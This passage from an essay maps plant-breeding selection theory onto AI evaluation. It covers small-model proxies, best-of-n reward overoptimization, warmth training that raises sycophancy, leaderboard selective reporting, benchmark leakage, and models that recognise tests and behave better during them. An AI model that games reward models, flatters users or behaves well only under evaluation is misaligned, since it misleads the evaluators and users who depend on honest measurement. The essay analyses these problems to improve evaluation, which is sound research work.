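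The small runs also use little compute. Magnusson and colleagues kept the ratio of text to parameters constant, so the compute for a run rises with the square of the model's size. A run at 150 million parameters uses about 2% as much compute as one at 1 billion, and all 25 small runs use little more than half as much as one large run. A developer who instead used three large runs to test three recipes directly would gain only 0.85 standard deviations, even if those runs had no noise.

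With only 25 recipes, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9, rather than the measured 0.81. Many of the recipes are also similar. Five are versions of one collection, Dolma 1.7, some with the code or the Reddit posts removed, and three more mix it with another collection. Small models' scores probably distinguish Dolma from a very different collection more reliably than they distinguish two versions of Dolma, so a developer choosing among close variants should expect less than 80% accuracy.

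The experiment also tests only one of the developer's two stand-ins, small models in place of large ones. It compares scores on the same benchmarks at two model sizes, but does not test whether those scores predict performance in real use. Models with 1 billion parameters are tiny by current standards, so developers of leading models have to extrapolate much further than Magnusson and colleagues did.

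Some benchmarks were far easier to predict than others. A developer could predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with 100,000 times less computing than the large runs needed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only predictors that did better than guessing were partly trained copies of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves.

Ranking recipes at one model size can't predict a crossover, where a recipe that is behind in small models gets ahead in large ones. Breeders would call this genotype-by-environment interaction, with model size as the environment. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results at several sizes and extrapolating it, which could in principle detect crossovers. None gave better decisions than ranking at one size for the same amount of computing. The recipes' curves cross frequently, but it's hard to tell how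 many of the crossings are noise.

Changing the measurement helped more. A very small model almost never writes a working program, so every recipe scores close to zero on a coding test, but the probability the model assigns to the correct program still differs between recipes. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked small models by the probability of the right answer, decision accuracy exceeded 80% on two coding tests and several other benchmarks, using 0.01% of the computing of the large runs. This probability works like a secondary trait that is more heritable than the target at the size used for selection. Closer to the target size, plain accuracy usually became the better predictor.

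### Signal, noise and heritability

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to identify which benchmarks predict well using little compute. They define signal as the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models, divided by the group's mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by that model's mean score. The signal-to-noise ratio is signal divided by noise.

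Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio measured on small DataDecide models had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy. Signal alone and noise alone predicted decision accuracy poorly. The 0.79 is probably slightly too high because Heineman and colleagues tried about 20 other measures of spread and kept the one with the highest correlation, though many of the others gave similar results.

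The ratio is closely related to heritability, or reliability in the case of AI. The highest and lowest of 25 normally distributed scores are on average 3.93 standard deviations apart. A signal-to-noise ratio of s among 25 models therefore implies a reliability of roughly

1 − (3.93/s)²

This is 0.38 for a ratio of 5, 0.85 for 10 and 0.96 for 20. Noise alone would give a group of 25 identical models a ratio of about 3.9.

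Heritability doesn't depend on how many lines a breeder tests, but the signal-to-noise ratio rises with the number of models, because a larger group tends to have more extreme members. A group of five models would have a ratio about 40% lower than a group of 25 from the same population. Ratios are therefore comparable only between groups of the same size.

The ratio also leaves out the noise between random starts. If an unlucky random start lowers all of a model's last checkpoints by 2 points, those 2 points enter the ratio as a real difference between models. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 extra models to check this, and found that benchmarks with more noise between checkpoints also have more noise between random starts. That supports using the ratio to compare benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of noise are equally large.

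A high ratio also doesn't guarantee that small and large models rank the recipes in the same order, just as a high heritability doesn't guarantee a high genetic correlation with yield. The table shows this for SQuAD, a reading test. The ratios come from models with 1 billion parameters. The decision accuracies show how well models with 150 million parameters predict the ranking of recipes at 1 billion. Bits per byte measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length.

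| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest ending) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 60% | 62% |

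Bits per byte raised decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks, but part of the improvement comes from changing what is being predicted. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same measure for small and large models, so the 90% decision accuracy on Minerva MATH means that small models' bits per byte predict large models' bits per byte. Magnusson and colleagues found that on mathematics a similar measure in small models hardly predicted how many problems the large models solved. Bits per byte is therefore much less useful to a developer who cares about solved problems than the table suggests.

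Averaging the scores of a model's last few checkpoints is a safer improvement. When Heineman and colleagues did this at both model sizes, decision accuracy for the average of all 30 benchmarks rose from 68.9% to 71.3%, equivalent to a rise in correlation from 0.56 to 0.62. For individual benchmarks, most changes were smaller than one percentage point, and some were slightly negative. Averaging checkpoints from one run can't remove an error that affects the whole run, just as adding plots in one field can't remove an error that affects the whole field.

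Dropping noisy parts of a benchmark also improved decision accuracy. MMLU tests knowledge of 57 subjects, and the 16 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the full test. For AutoBencher, a benchmark that a language model generated, keeping only six parts raised it by 5 points. This method is a crude selection index with weights of one and zero. Because the weights depend on noise and not on the target, a developer could drop the subject its customers need most.

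A low ratio might also be a sign of badly written questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, 10 were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. We would expect about seven by chance, so the evidence is weak.

### Picking the best of many answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the best-known experiment on the limits of best-of-n selection. Human grades would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" judge. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. A smaller model then picked the answer it scored highest out of n, and the gold model graded that answer.

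Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by

d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

This is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the distribution of selected answers differs from that of ordinary ones. The average gain in gold score followed the curve

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and then falls. They chose this curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

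One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado. The reward model's score for its choice rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, so scores on individual questions don't follow the average curve smoothly.

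The breeders' formula instead predicts that, under normality, gain rises almost linearly with d, because selection intensity for the best of n is about 1.3 times d for any n from 2 to 60,000. The term αd in the fitted curve corresponds to that line, and −βd² is the departure from it. The table compares the formula with the fitted curve for a reward model whose scores correlate at 0.6 with the gold scores, using illustrative values of 0.8 for α and 0.2 for β. Gains are in standard deviations of the gold score.

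| Answers | d | Intensity | Breeders' formula | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 4.26 | 2.55 | 0.53 |

The linear formula therefore becomes inaccurate before the turning point. It is nearly correct for two answers but clearly too high for ten. At the peak, the gain is exactly half of αd, whatever the values of α and β. If somebody grades a sample of the selected answers, a developer can see the gain falling below the line and treat this as an early warning of the peak.

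Even the reward model's own scores departed slightly from the formula. If the scores were normally distributed, the top score should rise almost linearly with d, but Gao and colleagues found that it curved slightly downwards. This suggests that the scores have a somewhat lighter upper tail than a normal distribution.

Independent normal noise alone can't turn a gain into a loss, so Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from extremal Goodhart, in which the selected answers become less like those the reward model learned from. In support of this, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Reward models of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

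The peak came at almost the same d whether the model writing the answers had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from selection, probably because its unselected answers were already better.

The gold judge is also a reward model, so the experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a large one. It can't detect a fault that both share, such as a preference for confident answers. The turning point could be different with human judges.

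### More data and more answers

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Their gold judge had 70 billion parameters, and their reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions.

The highest achievable gain rose linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added slightly less than the one before. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gain and a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, too small a difference to show which was better. For the larger reward models trained on error-free comparisons, the square-root curve fitted significantly better. The pattern also held when a third of the comparisons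 had the wrong answer marked as better.

Aouad and colleagues explain the result with a simple model in which answers have independent, normally distributed quality. A reward model trained on M comparisons has information about at most 2M answers, so it can do no better than pick the best of those. The expected quality of the best of 2M normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log 2M). If the program can choose among n answers to a question, the gain also can't grow faster than √(2 log n), so the smaller of 2M and n sets the limit.

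In the breeders' formula, the correlation between score and quality stays constant however many candidates the selector tests, so the formula includes only the limit on answers. Aouad and colleagues simplify in the opposite direction by assuming that a comparison between two answers gives no information about similar answers. Real reward models do generalise, so the Aouad model's good fit doesn't prove that its explanation is right.

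They also used the gold scores to find each peak. A developer without a gold judge would have to guess the best number of answers, and would gain less.

Some theoretical results make that guess easier. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions about the scores, that average true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. Once quality starts to fall, then, testing more answers won't raise it again, but quality that is still rising may fall later.

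For questions with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* distinguishes choosing among a few answers from choosing among many. Picking the higher-scoring of two answers beats taking one at random if a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. With very many answers, only the upper tails of the score distributions for right and wrong answers matter, so a reward model can also reduce accuracy when n is small and improve it when n is large. A developer who tests only small values of n could therefore reject a reward model that would have worked well with hundreds of answers.

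The paper also proposes a way to stop early without knowing which answers are right. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, assumes the one with the higher mean represents the right answers, and estimates when wrong answers will catch up. This seems risky on hard questions, where a group of high-scoring answers may all share the same common mistake.

Another remedy is to select less strictly. Soft best-of-n picks an answer at random, giving higher-scoring answers a better chance. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on robot-control models. As the number of candidates grew, ordinary best-of-n increasingly picked those whose scores were too high. With 75 candidates, soft selection helped a little, but no single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations under every type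 of scoring error.

Optimising for a proxy doesn't always turn gains into losses. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised behaviour for imperfect rewards in simple simulated worlds, such as a grid with a cliff along one edge. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That figure isn't an estimate for language models, because the researchers chose the worlds and made the proxies by mixing the true reward with an unrelated one. The optimisation was also more like training than selection.

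When Gao and colleagues trained a language model to raise its reward score, the gold score again rose and then fell, following d(α − β log d). Training moved the model much further, as measured by d, than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so equal values of d don't mean equal risk for the two methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

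### Training for warmth

The experiments above measure one target, but a breeder would also want to know how other traits changed. The clearest evidence on that comes from training. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to be warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five existing models further on the rewritten conversations.

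They tested the models before and after on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, on medical questions. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average increase on any of the four tests.)

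The gap was wider in conversations where warmth might matter most. The warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals' when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief.

Standard benchmarks would mostly not have revealed the problem. Four of the five models kept roughly the same scores on MMLU and school mathematics, and the smallest lost 8.6 points on MMLU but not on mathematics. A developer who checked for side effects with these benchmarks would have released the warm models believing that only their tone had changed.

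To check that warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models gave shorter answers, but controlling for length only reduced the average increase in errors to 7.0 points. In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher also instructed two models to be warm instead of training them. Errors rose again, though less consistently than after training.

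The warm and cold groups resemble the high and low groups in a divergent selection experiment. If warmth and accuracy were linked equally in both directions, cold training should have improved accuracy about as much as warm training reduced it. But only one of the three cold models improved, while the other two stayed about as accurate as their originals. The comparison is rough because the cold training may not have changed the models' style as much as the warm training did.

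Training for warmth is not selection, so the experiment gives no correlation to put into the breeders' formula. Among existing models, the warmest might even be the most accurate. To measure the effect of selection, researchers could train many versions of a model without aiming for warmth, select the warmest tenth and measure that group's accuracy.

The reason for the side effect matters more to developers who continue training. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language in human writing tends to appear alongside agreement and softened truths, so a model that learns one also learns the other. If so, a developer might separate the two by training on warm replies that also correct the user's mistakes. The researchers didn't test this, and all five models are now old.

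### Repeated rounds

Breeders select again in every generation, and the correlation between the proxy trait and the target trait can weaken as they do. The experiments on training data and best-of-n selection have only one round of selection, so they could not reveal a slow loss of variation or a side effect that accumulates over repeated rounds.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) comes closest to a repeated design. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model on people's preferences and then trains a language model to score well on it. Wolf and colleagues did this four times in a row with a small language model. In each round they collected new preferences on the latest model's answers and trained a new reward model. The preferences came from a larger reward model instead of people.

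Retraining the proxy improved the gold score. In the first round, the gold score eventually fell below the starting model's during training, but after four rounds it stayed above the starting model's. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between proxy and gold scores remained at the end.

Training the reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far gave the best results. In the barley simulations of Neyhart and colleagues, however, using only recent data worked slightly better than using all the data. The amount of data may explain the difference. Wolf and colleagues collected preferences on only 1,000 questions per round, so discarding any hurt the results, whereas the barley programme had hundreds of recent lines available as training data.

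The most successful method also went back to the original language model at the start of every round. Only the reward model improved from one round to the next, so the method is more like re-estimating a selection index than like breeding. The version that most resembles breeding, which started each round from the previous round's model, did worst. It over-optimized against the reward model in the first two rounds and never recovered. In the third and fourth rounds, its average gold score was no higher than the starting model's. Starting from a blend of the previous round's starting and final models worked better, but not as well as starting from the original model.

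The result from Wolf and colleagues seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' prediction that dividing a given amount of training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should raise the final gold score by βd log k. The prediction assumes that each round continues from the last and covers only 1/k of the distance. Wolf and colleagues ran every round at full length, so their models had already passed the peak before the next reward model was introduced. A fair test of the prediction would stop each round early.

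To study repeated selection in training, a developer could take the best of 25 training recipes by benchmark score, make 25 variants of it, choose the best variant by the same benchmarks and continue for ten rounds. With 150-million-parameter models, the selection would take about as much compute as six training runs at 1 billion parameters. Training two 1-billion-parameter models per round, one on the selected recipe and one on a randomly picked variant, would add 20 more runs. The developer could then test these larger models on tasks that played no part in the selection and see whether each round still brought as much improvement as the first.

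## Case reports of scores shaped by the test

The breeding formulas take the correlation between a secondary trait and yield as given. Selection can weaken that correlation over generations, but maize plants don't change when they silk because a breeder is recording the date. AI developers, however, know which scores buyers look at and can change what they submit, train on and publish. Some models can also distinguish a test from ordinary use. The evidence comes mostly from individual cases, and the people involved dispute some of it.

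### Publishing the best of many variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, which scores models by users' votes, and published the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested from January to March 2025, when it was about to release Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic labs.

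Suppose all 27 versions are equally good. On the usual scale for such scores, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A model that wins about half of its n votes has a score with a standard error of roughly 347/√n points, or 11 points for 1,000 votes. The highest of 27 normal draws is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about 22 points too high. The table gives this error for other numbers of versions and votes.

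| Votes per version | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

A lead of 22 points means winning 53% of votes instead of 50%, a difference few users would notice. It can still move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

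Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied correctly that the two scores' margins of error overlap. With margins of about 21 points either way, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But this supports the criticism, since a developer who can submit repeatedly and publish only one result benefits from this noise.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported inconsistent gains of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, objects that the larger figures mix luck with real differences between versions. It argues that finding the version that is really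 better is part of what a benchmark is for.

Both effects normally occur together. Suppose the true scores of the 27 versions have a standard deviation of 15 points and each version gets 1,000 votes. The top scorer will be about 37 points above the average, with 24 points coming from a higher true score and 13 from luck. The 24 points are a legitimate result of selection, but they still give the developer an advantage over a rival who had to choose a version without votes.

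Real differences of this size are plausible. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. They scored 1059 and 1097. Noise alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. The scores don't show whether that version would also be better at a buyer's work.

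Arena denies favouring large companies. It says any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, and its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, because Arena runs the leaderboard and several of its critics work for Cohere, which competes on it. Singh and colleagues had no access to Meta's private scores, so they could count the versions but not measure how much Meta gained.

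### Test questions in the training data

Private testing also gives developers data, because a developer who runs a model on its own servers receives every question that Arena's users put to it. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions they received in December 2024 recurred word for word in January 2025.

To see how much such data could help, they trained models on equal amounts of material but varied the share from Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 Arena-style questions judged by a language model, and Arena objects that it is not a valid substitute for live voting by people. ArenaHard and Arena scores correlate at 98.6% across existing models, but that does not show that training that raises one will raise the other equally.

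A clearer way to detect leaked questions is to write new ones of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, had been public for years, so its questions could easily have entered training data. The researchers commissioned about 1,200 new problems, matched in difficulty to the old ones. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but many of the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

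With this many questions, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 points. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's questions also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests partial memorisation. But all the models could solve many problems they had never seen, so leakage explained only part of their scores.

Leaked questions distort a ranking when they raise some models' scores more than others, and more testing doesn't average out these differences. Suppose true ability has a standard deviation of 4 points and noise has one of 2 points. The benchmark's reliability is 16/20, or 0.8, and its scores correlate with ability at 0.89. If leaked questions then add an independent advantage with a standard deviation of 3 points, each model keeps its advantage on every rerun. The benchmark's reliability therefore appears to rise to 25/29, or 0.86, even though its correlation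 with ability falls to 0.74.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also change the link between score and target by behaving differently when it recognises a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that being aware of a test made models less likely to take covert actions. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, so their figures may not hold for current ones.

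Whether a model recognises that it is being tested probably matters more for tests of conduct than for tests of skill. A model that recognises a mathematics test still has to solve the problems, but if it recognises a safety test, it can behave well just until the test ends.

Selection can make this worse even if nobody intends it. Suppose two release candidates misbehave in 10% of the situations they take to be real and in 1% of those they take to be tests. Neither mistakes real use for a test, but the first recognises 40% of tests and the second recognises 80%. The first will then misbehave in 6.4% of tests and the second in 2.8%. Both misbehave equally often in real use, so a developer who picks the second will have selected for recognising tests.

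### Weeds that look like rice

The nearest case in plants is Vavilovian mimicry, in which a weed evolves to resemble a crop because people remove the plants that look different. It is named after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov, who wrote about crops and their weeds in the 1920s.

Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* describes a form of barnyard grass, a weed of rice fields, that mimics rice. Most barnyard grass sprawls along the ground and has red stems, but the mimic grows upright and has green stems, so farmers who weeded by hand tended to miss it. Genetic comparisons suggest that it evolved from the ordinary form in the Yangtze basin about 1,000 years ago. Mimic seedlings hold their side shoots closer to the main stem, and the genome regions that selection appears to have changed include a gene known to control the angle of those shoots.

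The farmers wanted a field without weeds, and their proxy was whether a plant looked like rice. Suppose a weed that mimics rice is twice as likely as an ordinary weed to survive weeding, its offspring resemble it, and the two kinds produce equal numbers of seeds. If one weed in 1,000 is a mimic at the start, the ratio of mimics to ordinary weeds doubles each season, and after ten seasons about half of the weeds are mimics. The farmers may see fewer weeds even though the field contains as many as before.

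Ordinary barnyard grass is a serious weed in the United States, but the mimic has never become widespread in the country's main rice-growing region. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, suspects this is because American farmers use machines instead of weeding by hand. That fits the explanation, although the two regions differ in other ways.

The developer's choice between the two release candidates works the same way, because a useful difference already exists and selection makes it more common. But weeds adapt over many generations, and only to weeding that has already happened. A developer can read the description of a new benchmark and train for it before anyone has run it. A model that has learned what tests usually look like may also recognise one it has never seen, and change its behaviour within a single conversation. A tester who switches benchmarks may therefore gain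 none of the time that farmers gain by switching to a new way of finding weeds.

### Acting on the measure

Causal Goodhart, unlike regressional and extremal Goodhart, requires someone to act on the measure, or on something connected with it, in a way that changes its relationship to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two school tests whose scores correlate partly because both reward general test-taking skill. If a teacher trains that skill in every pupil, the scores may rise while the correlation between them falls. A teacher who alters the marks breaks their connection with learning altogether.

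In an example from Gao and colleagues, a reward model for language models can learn to give long answers higher scores because informative answers may be both longer and better. Choosing answers by that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

In adversarial Goodhart, another party with different goals responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. In the first, the other party knows how the selector will choose, and arranges the candidates to suit itself. In the second, the selector creates the problem by offering a reward. They illustrate the second with a possibly untrue story about a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

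A case can fall under more than one heading. Publishing only the highest score from 27 equally good versions is regressional because the winning version was merely lucky. It is also adversarial for a buyer who doesn't know about the other 26, because the developer wants the sale and chooses which score the buyer sees. Training on leaked questions is causal if accidental, and adversarial if the developer does it to raise the score.

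In 2022, Gao and colleagues left adversarial Goodhart out of their analysis because they thought their models were too weak for it, and they warned that their curves might not hold for more capable models. Later evidence that models recognise tests makes that warning more relevant, though a model can recognise a test without planning to deceive the tester.

### A general account of proxy failure

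In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) propose that all these cases have a common structure, in which a "regulator" rewards or selects "agents" by a proxy for its goal. The agents need not be people, or even conscious. In their opening example, the French colonial government in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats in 1902 by paying residents for rat tails. Rats without tails soon appeared in the city, and some people began breeding rats for their tails.

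They expect pressure towards failure when the proxy has consequences for the agents and some ways of raising the proxy don't advance the goal equally. Ways that raise only the proxy often seem to be easier, so agents tend to find them. For example, 18 newborn opossums may race for 13 teats. Newborn marsupials have very strong forearms, and one that puts its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier rival to a teat.

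A proxy can stay informative under pressure if agents can't raise it without advancing the goal, or if the regulator also faces consequences for relying on a bad one. For instance, a company that rewards its staff for useless work may go bankrupt. On this account, a test that counts only finished projects a client would accept should be harder to exploit than a multiple-choice benchmark. John and colleagues also report a recurring result from economics, that an employer should reward a measure less strongly when employees can distort it. Buyers could apply this by giving less weight to scores that developers can easily influence.

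In a commentary published with the article, Jonathan Bartlett objects that John and colleagues confuse natural selection with intentional choice. People can choose an action for a benefit they foresee, whereas natural selection can only favour what already works. Bartlett adds that selection removes bad proxies but can't create new ones. John and colleagues reply that they meant only that the two processes have similar effects, and that proxies can therefore fail under both.

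Their reply is enough to defend the general pattern, but Bartlett's distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because developers may prepare for a new method before it is used, which weeds cannot do.

Another difficulty is that the account doesn't predict how fast or how far a proxy will fail. John and colleagues expect failure to be more likely in more complex systems, but acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this. Biologists' models also give different results on whether reliable signals can last. In *The determinants of proxy treadmilling in evolutionary models of reliable signals*, Harris (2024) traces the differences to each model's assumptions about Goodhart's law.

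In their reply to the commentaries, John and colleagues separate "open" failure, in which a proxy was poor to begin with, from "closed" failure, in which using the proxy makes it worse. ASI is a poor guide to yield in well-watered fields whether or not breeders use it, so that failure is open. Leaked benchmark questions are a closed failure if buyers' use of the score gives developers a stronger reason to train on them.

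### Secret questions, fresh questions and outside testers

The simplest protection against leaks is a held-out test, whose questions the tester keeps secret. However, to test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions there. The tester can ask the developer not to keep them, but usually can't check whether the developer has complied.

Keeping a test secret also doesn't prevent developers from selecting a model because it got lucky. On a secret test of 500 questions, the score of a model with a true success rate of 70% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If a developer submits 27 equally good versions, the highest score will be about 74%, or somewhat less if the versions tend to fail on the same questions.

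New questions solve the problem of leaks only temporarily. They cost money to write, and they have to be as difficult as the earlier set, or a drop in scores will look like evidence of leakage. Arena's users supply new questions for free, but about 20% of the questions in Singh and colleagues' sample were duplicates or near-duplicates of others. New questions also don't help with a model that recognises tests by their general form.

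Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to make every private score public permanently, and suggest limiting each developer to testing three versions at a time. Publishing all the scores would let readers judge how much of the winner's lead is probably luck. The three-version limit offers weaker protection, because the best of three equally good versions with 1,000 votes each still scores about 9 points too high, and a developer could test one group of three after another.

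Arena prefers to collect more votes after release. If a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena plans to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive. When 27 equally good versions get 2,000 votes each, the highest score starts about 16 points too high. If Arena pools the old and new votes, the score is still about 8 points too high when the label comes off. Using only the new votes would remove the error immediately. A developer who tests exactly ten versions would avoid the label, even though the expected error is 12 points.

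Independent testers can stop a developer from reporting only its favourable results if they publish all their findings. But the developer often still decides which version the testers receive. Singh and colleagues point out that the version on Arena's leaderboard is not guaranteed to be the one customers can use. Independent testers should therefore use an ordinary customer account. A buyer can do the same in a short trial on its own work, which no developer is likely to have trained for specifically.

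### How often this happens

Case reports show that developers and models can change the link between a score and its target, but not how often they do, because researchers look where they already suspect a problem or have data available. Singh and colleagues sampled votes from a single site over three months. The comparison of old and new mathematics problems covered many models, so it comes closer to showing how often this happens, but only for one benchmark and models from 2024.

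The most successful cases are the hardest to find. A model that recognises tests without revealing it may look well behaved, just as a farmer who counts weeds by eye will miss the ones that best mimic the crop. Case reports can also make the problem look more common than it is, because a scandal about one leaderboard attracts more attention than a benchmark that still works.

To estimate how common the problem is, researchers would have to test a random sample of model releases on fresh questions. If they checked 30 releases and found no inflated scores, the true share could still be as high as 10%.

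## Inheritance without sexual reproduction

A maize breeder has to cross the selected plants to get seed, and crossing determines how much of their advantage the offspring inherit. AI developers copy models, train them further, train other models on their outputs, or average their weights. None of these methods passes on traits exactly as crossing does, so the breeder's forecast of the next generation may not apply.

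### What sex does in breeding

Sexual reproduction can erase a breeder's entire gain from selection. Suppose a gene has two equally common variants, A and a. Plants with two copies of the same variant yield 8 tonnes per hectare, plants with one of each yield 10, and the population averages 9. If a breeder keeps only the mixed plants, the parents average 10, but only half their offspring are mixed, so the mean falls back to 9. Broad-sense heritability is 1 because all the variation in yield is genetic, but narrow-sense heritability is 0 because the advantage comes from having both variants and each parent passes on only one. Crossing also breaks up favourable combinations of different genes.

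Sexual reproduction creates new combinations of genes. Suppose one inbred line carries the good variants of five out of ten genes, and another carries the good variants of the other five. If the genes are inherited independently, inbred lines bred from the cross will carry five good variants on average, but about one in 18 will carry eight or more, and one in 1,024 will carry all ten. A line that only copied itself would need five separate beneficial mutations to carry all ten.

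### Potatoes, cassava and copied models

Farmers grow potatoes from tubers and cassava from pieces of stem, so all plants of a variety have practically the same genes. The breeder of such a crop crosses two parents once to get many seedlings that all differ. After that the breeder only selects, multiplying the best seedlings as clones and testing them over several seasons.

The farmer gets the clone's whole genetic value, including any favorable gene combinations, so the gain depends on broad-sense heritability. Suppose measured yields have a standard deviation of 4 tonnes per hectare, broad-sense heritability is 0.5 and narrow-sense heritability is 0.3. Keeping the best tenth of the clones raises the mean yield by 1.76 × 0.5 × 4, or 3.5 tonnes per hectare. If the breeder crosses those clones with each other, their seedlings will average 2.1 tonnes per hectare above the original mean.

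A company that runs a model unchanged is in the potato farmer's position, so it needs the correlation between whole true values, which can differ from the correlation between breeding values.

Copies of a model are even more alike than cloned potatoes. Tubers can carry viruses from one season to the next, so a potato variety may yield less over the years even though its genes haven't changed. A model file doesn't degrade in this way when it is copied. But developers often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, so a buyer should test the version it will use.

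Selecting among plants of a single clone achieves almost nothing, because almost all the differences between them are noise. Once a potato breeder has found the best seedling, further progress requires another cross. AI developers usually get new variants from further training, so selection in AI often resembles selection in a line of clones that change a little each time they reproduce.

### Keeping too few parents

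Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2026) modelled inheritance without sexual reproduction in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest*. Each generation has N candidates. The selector keeps the K with the highest measured values, and each of these leaves N/K offspring. An offspring's true value is its parent's true value plus a random inherited change. Its measured value is its true value plus new noise, which its own offspring don't inherit.

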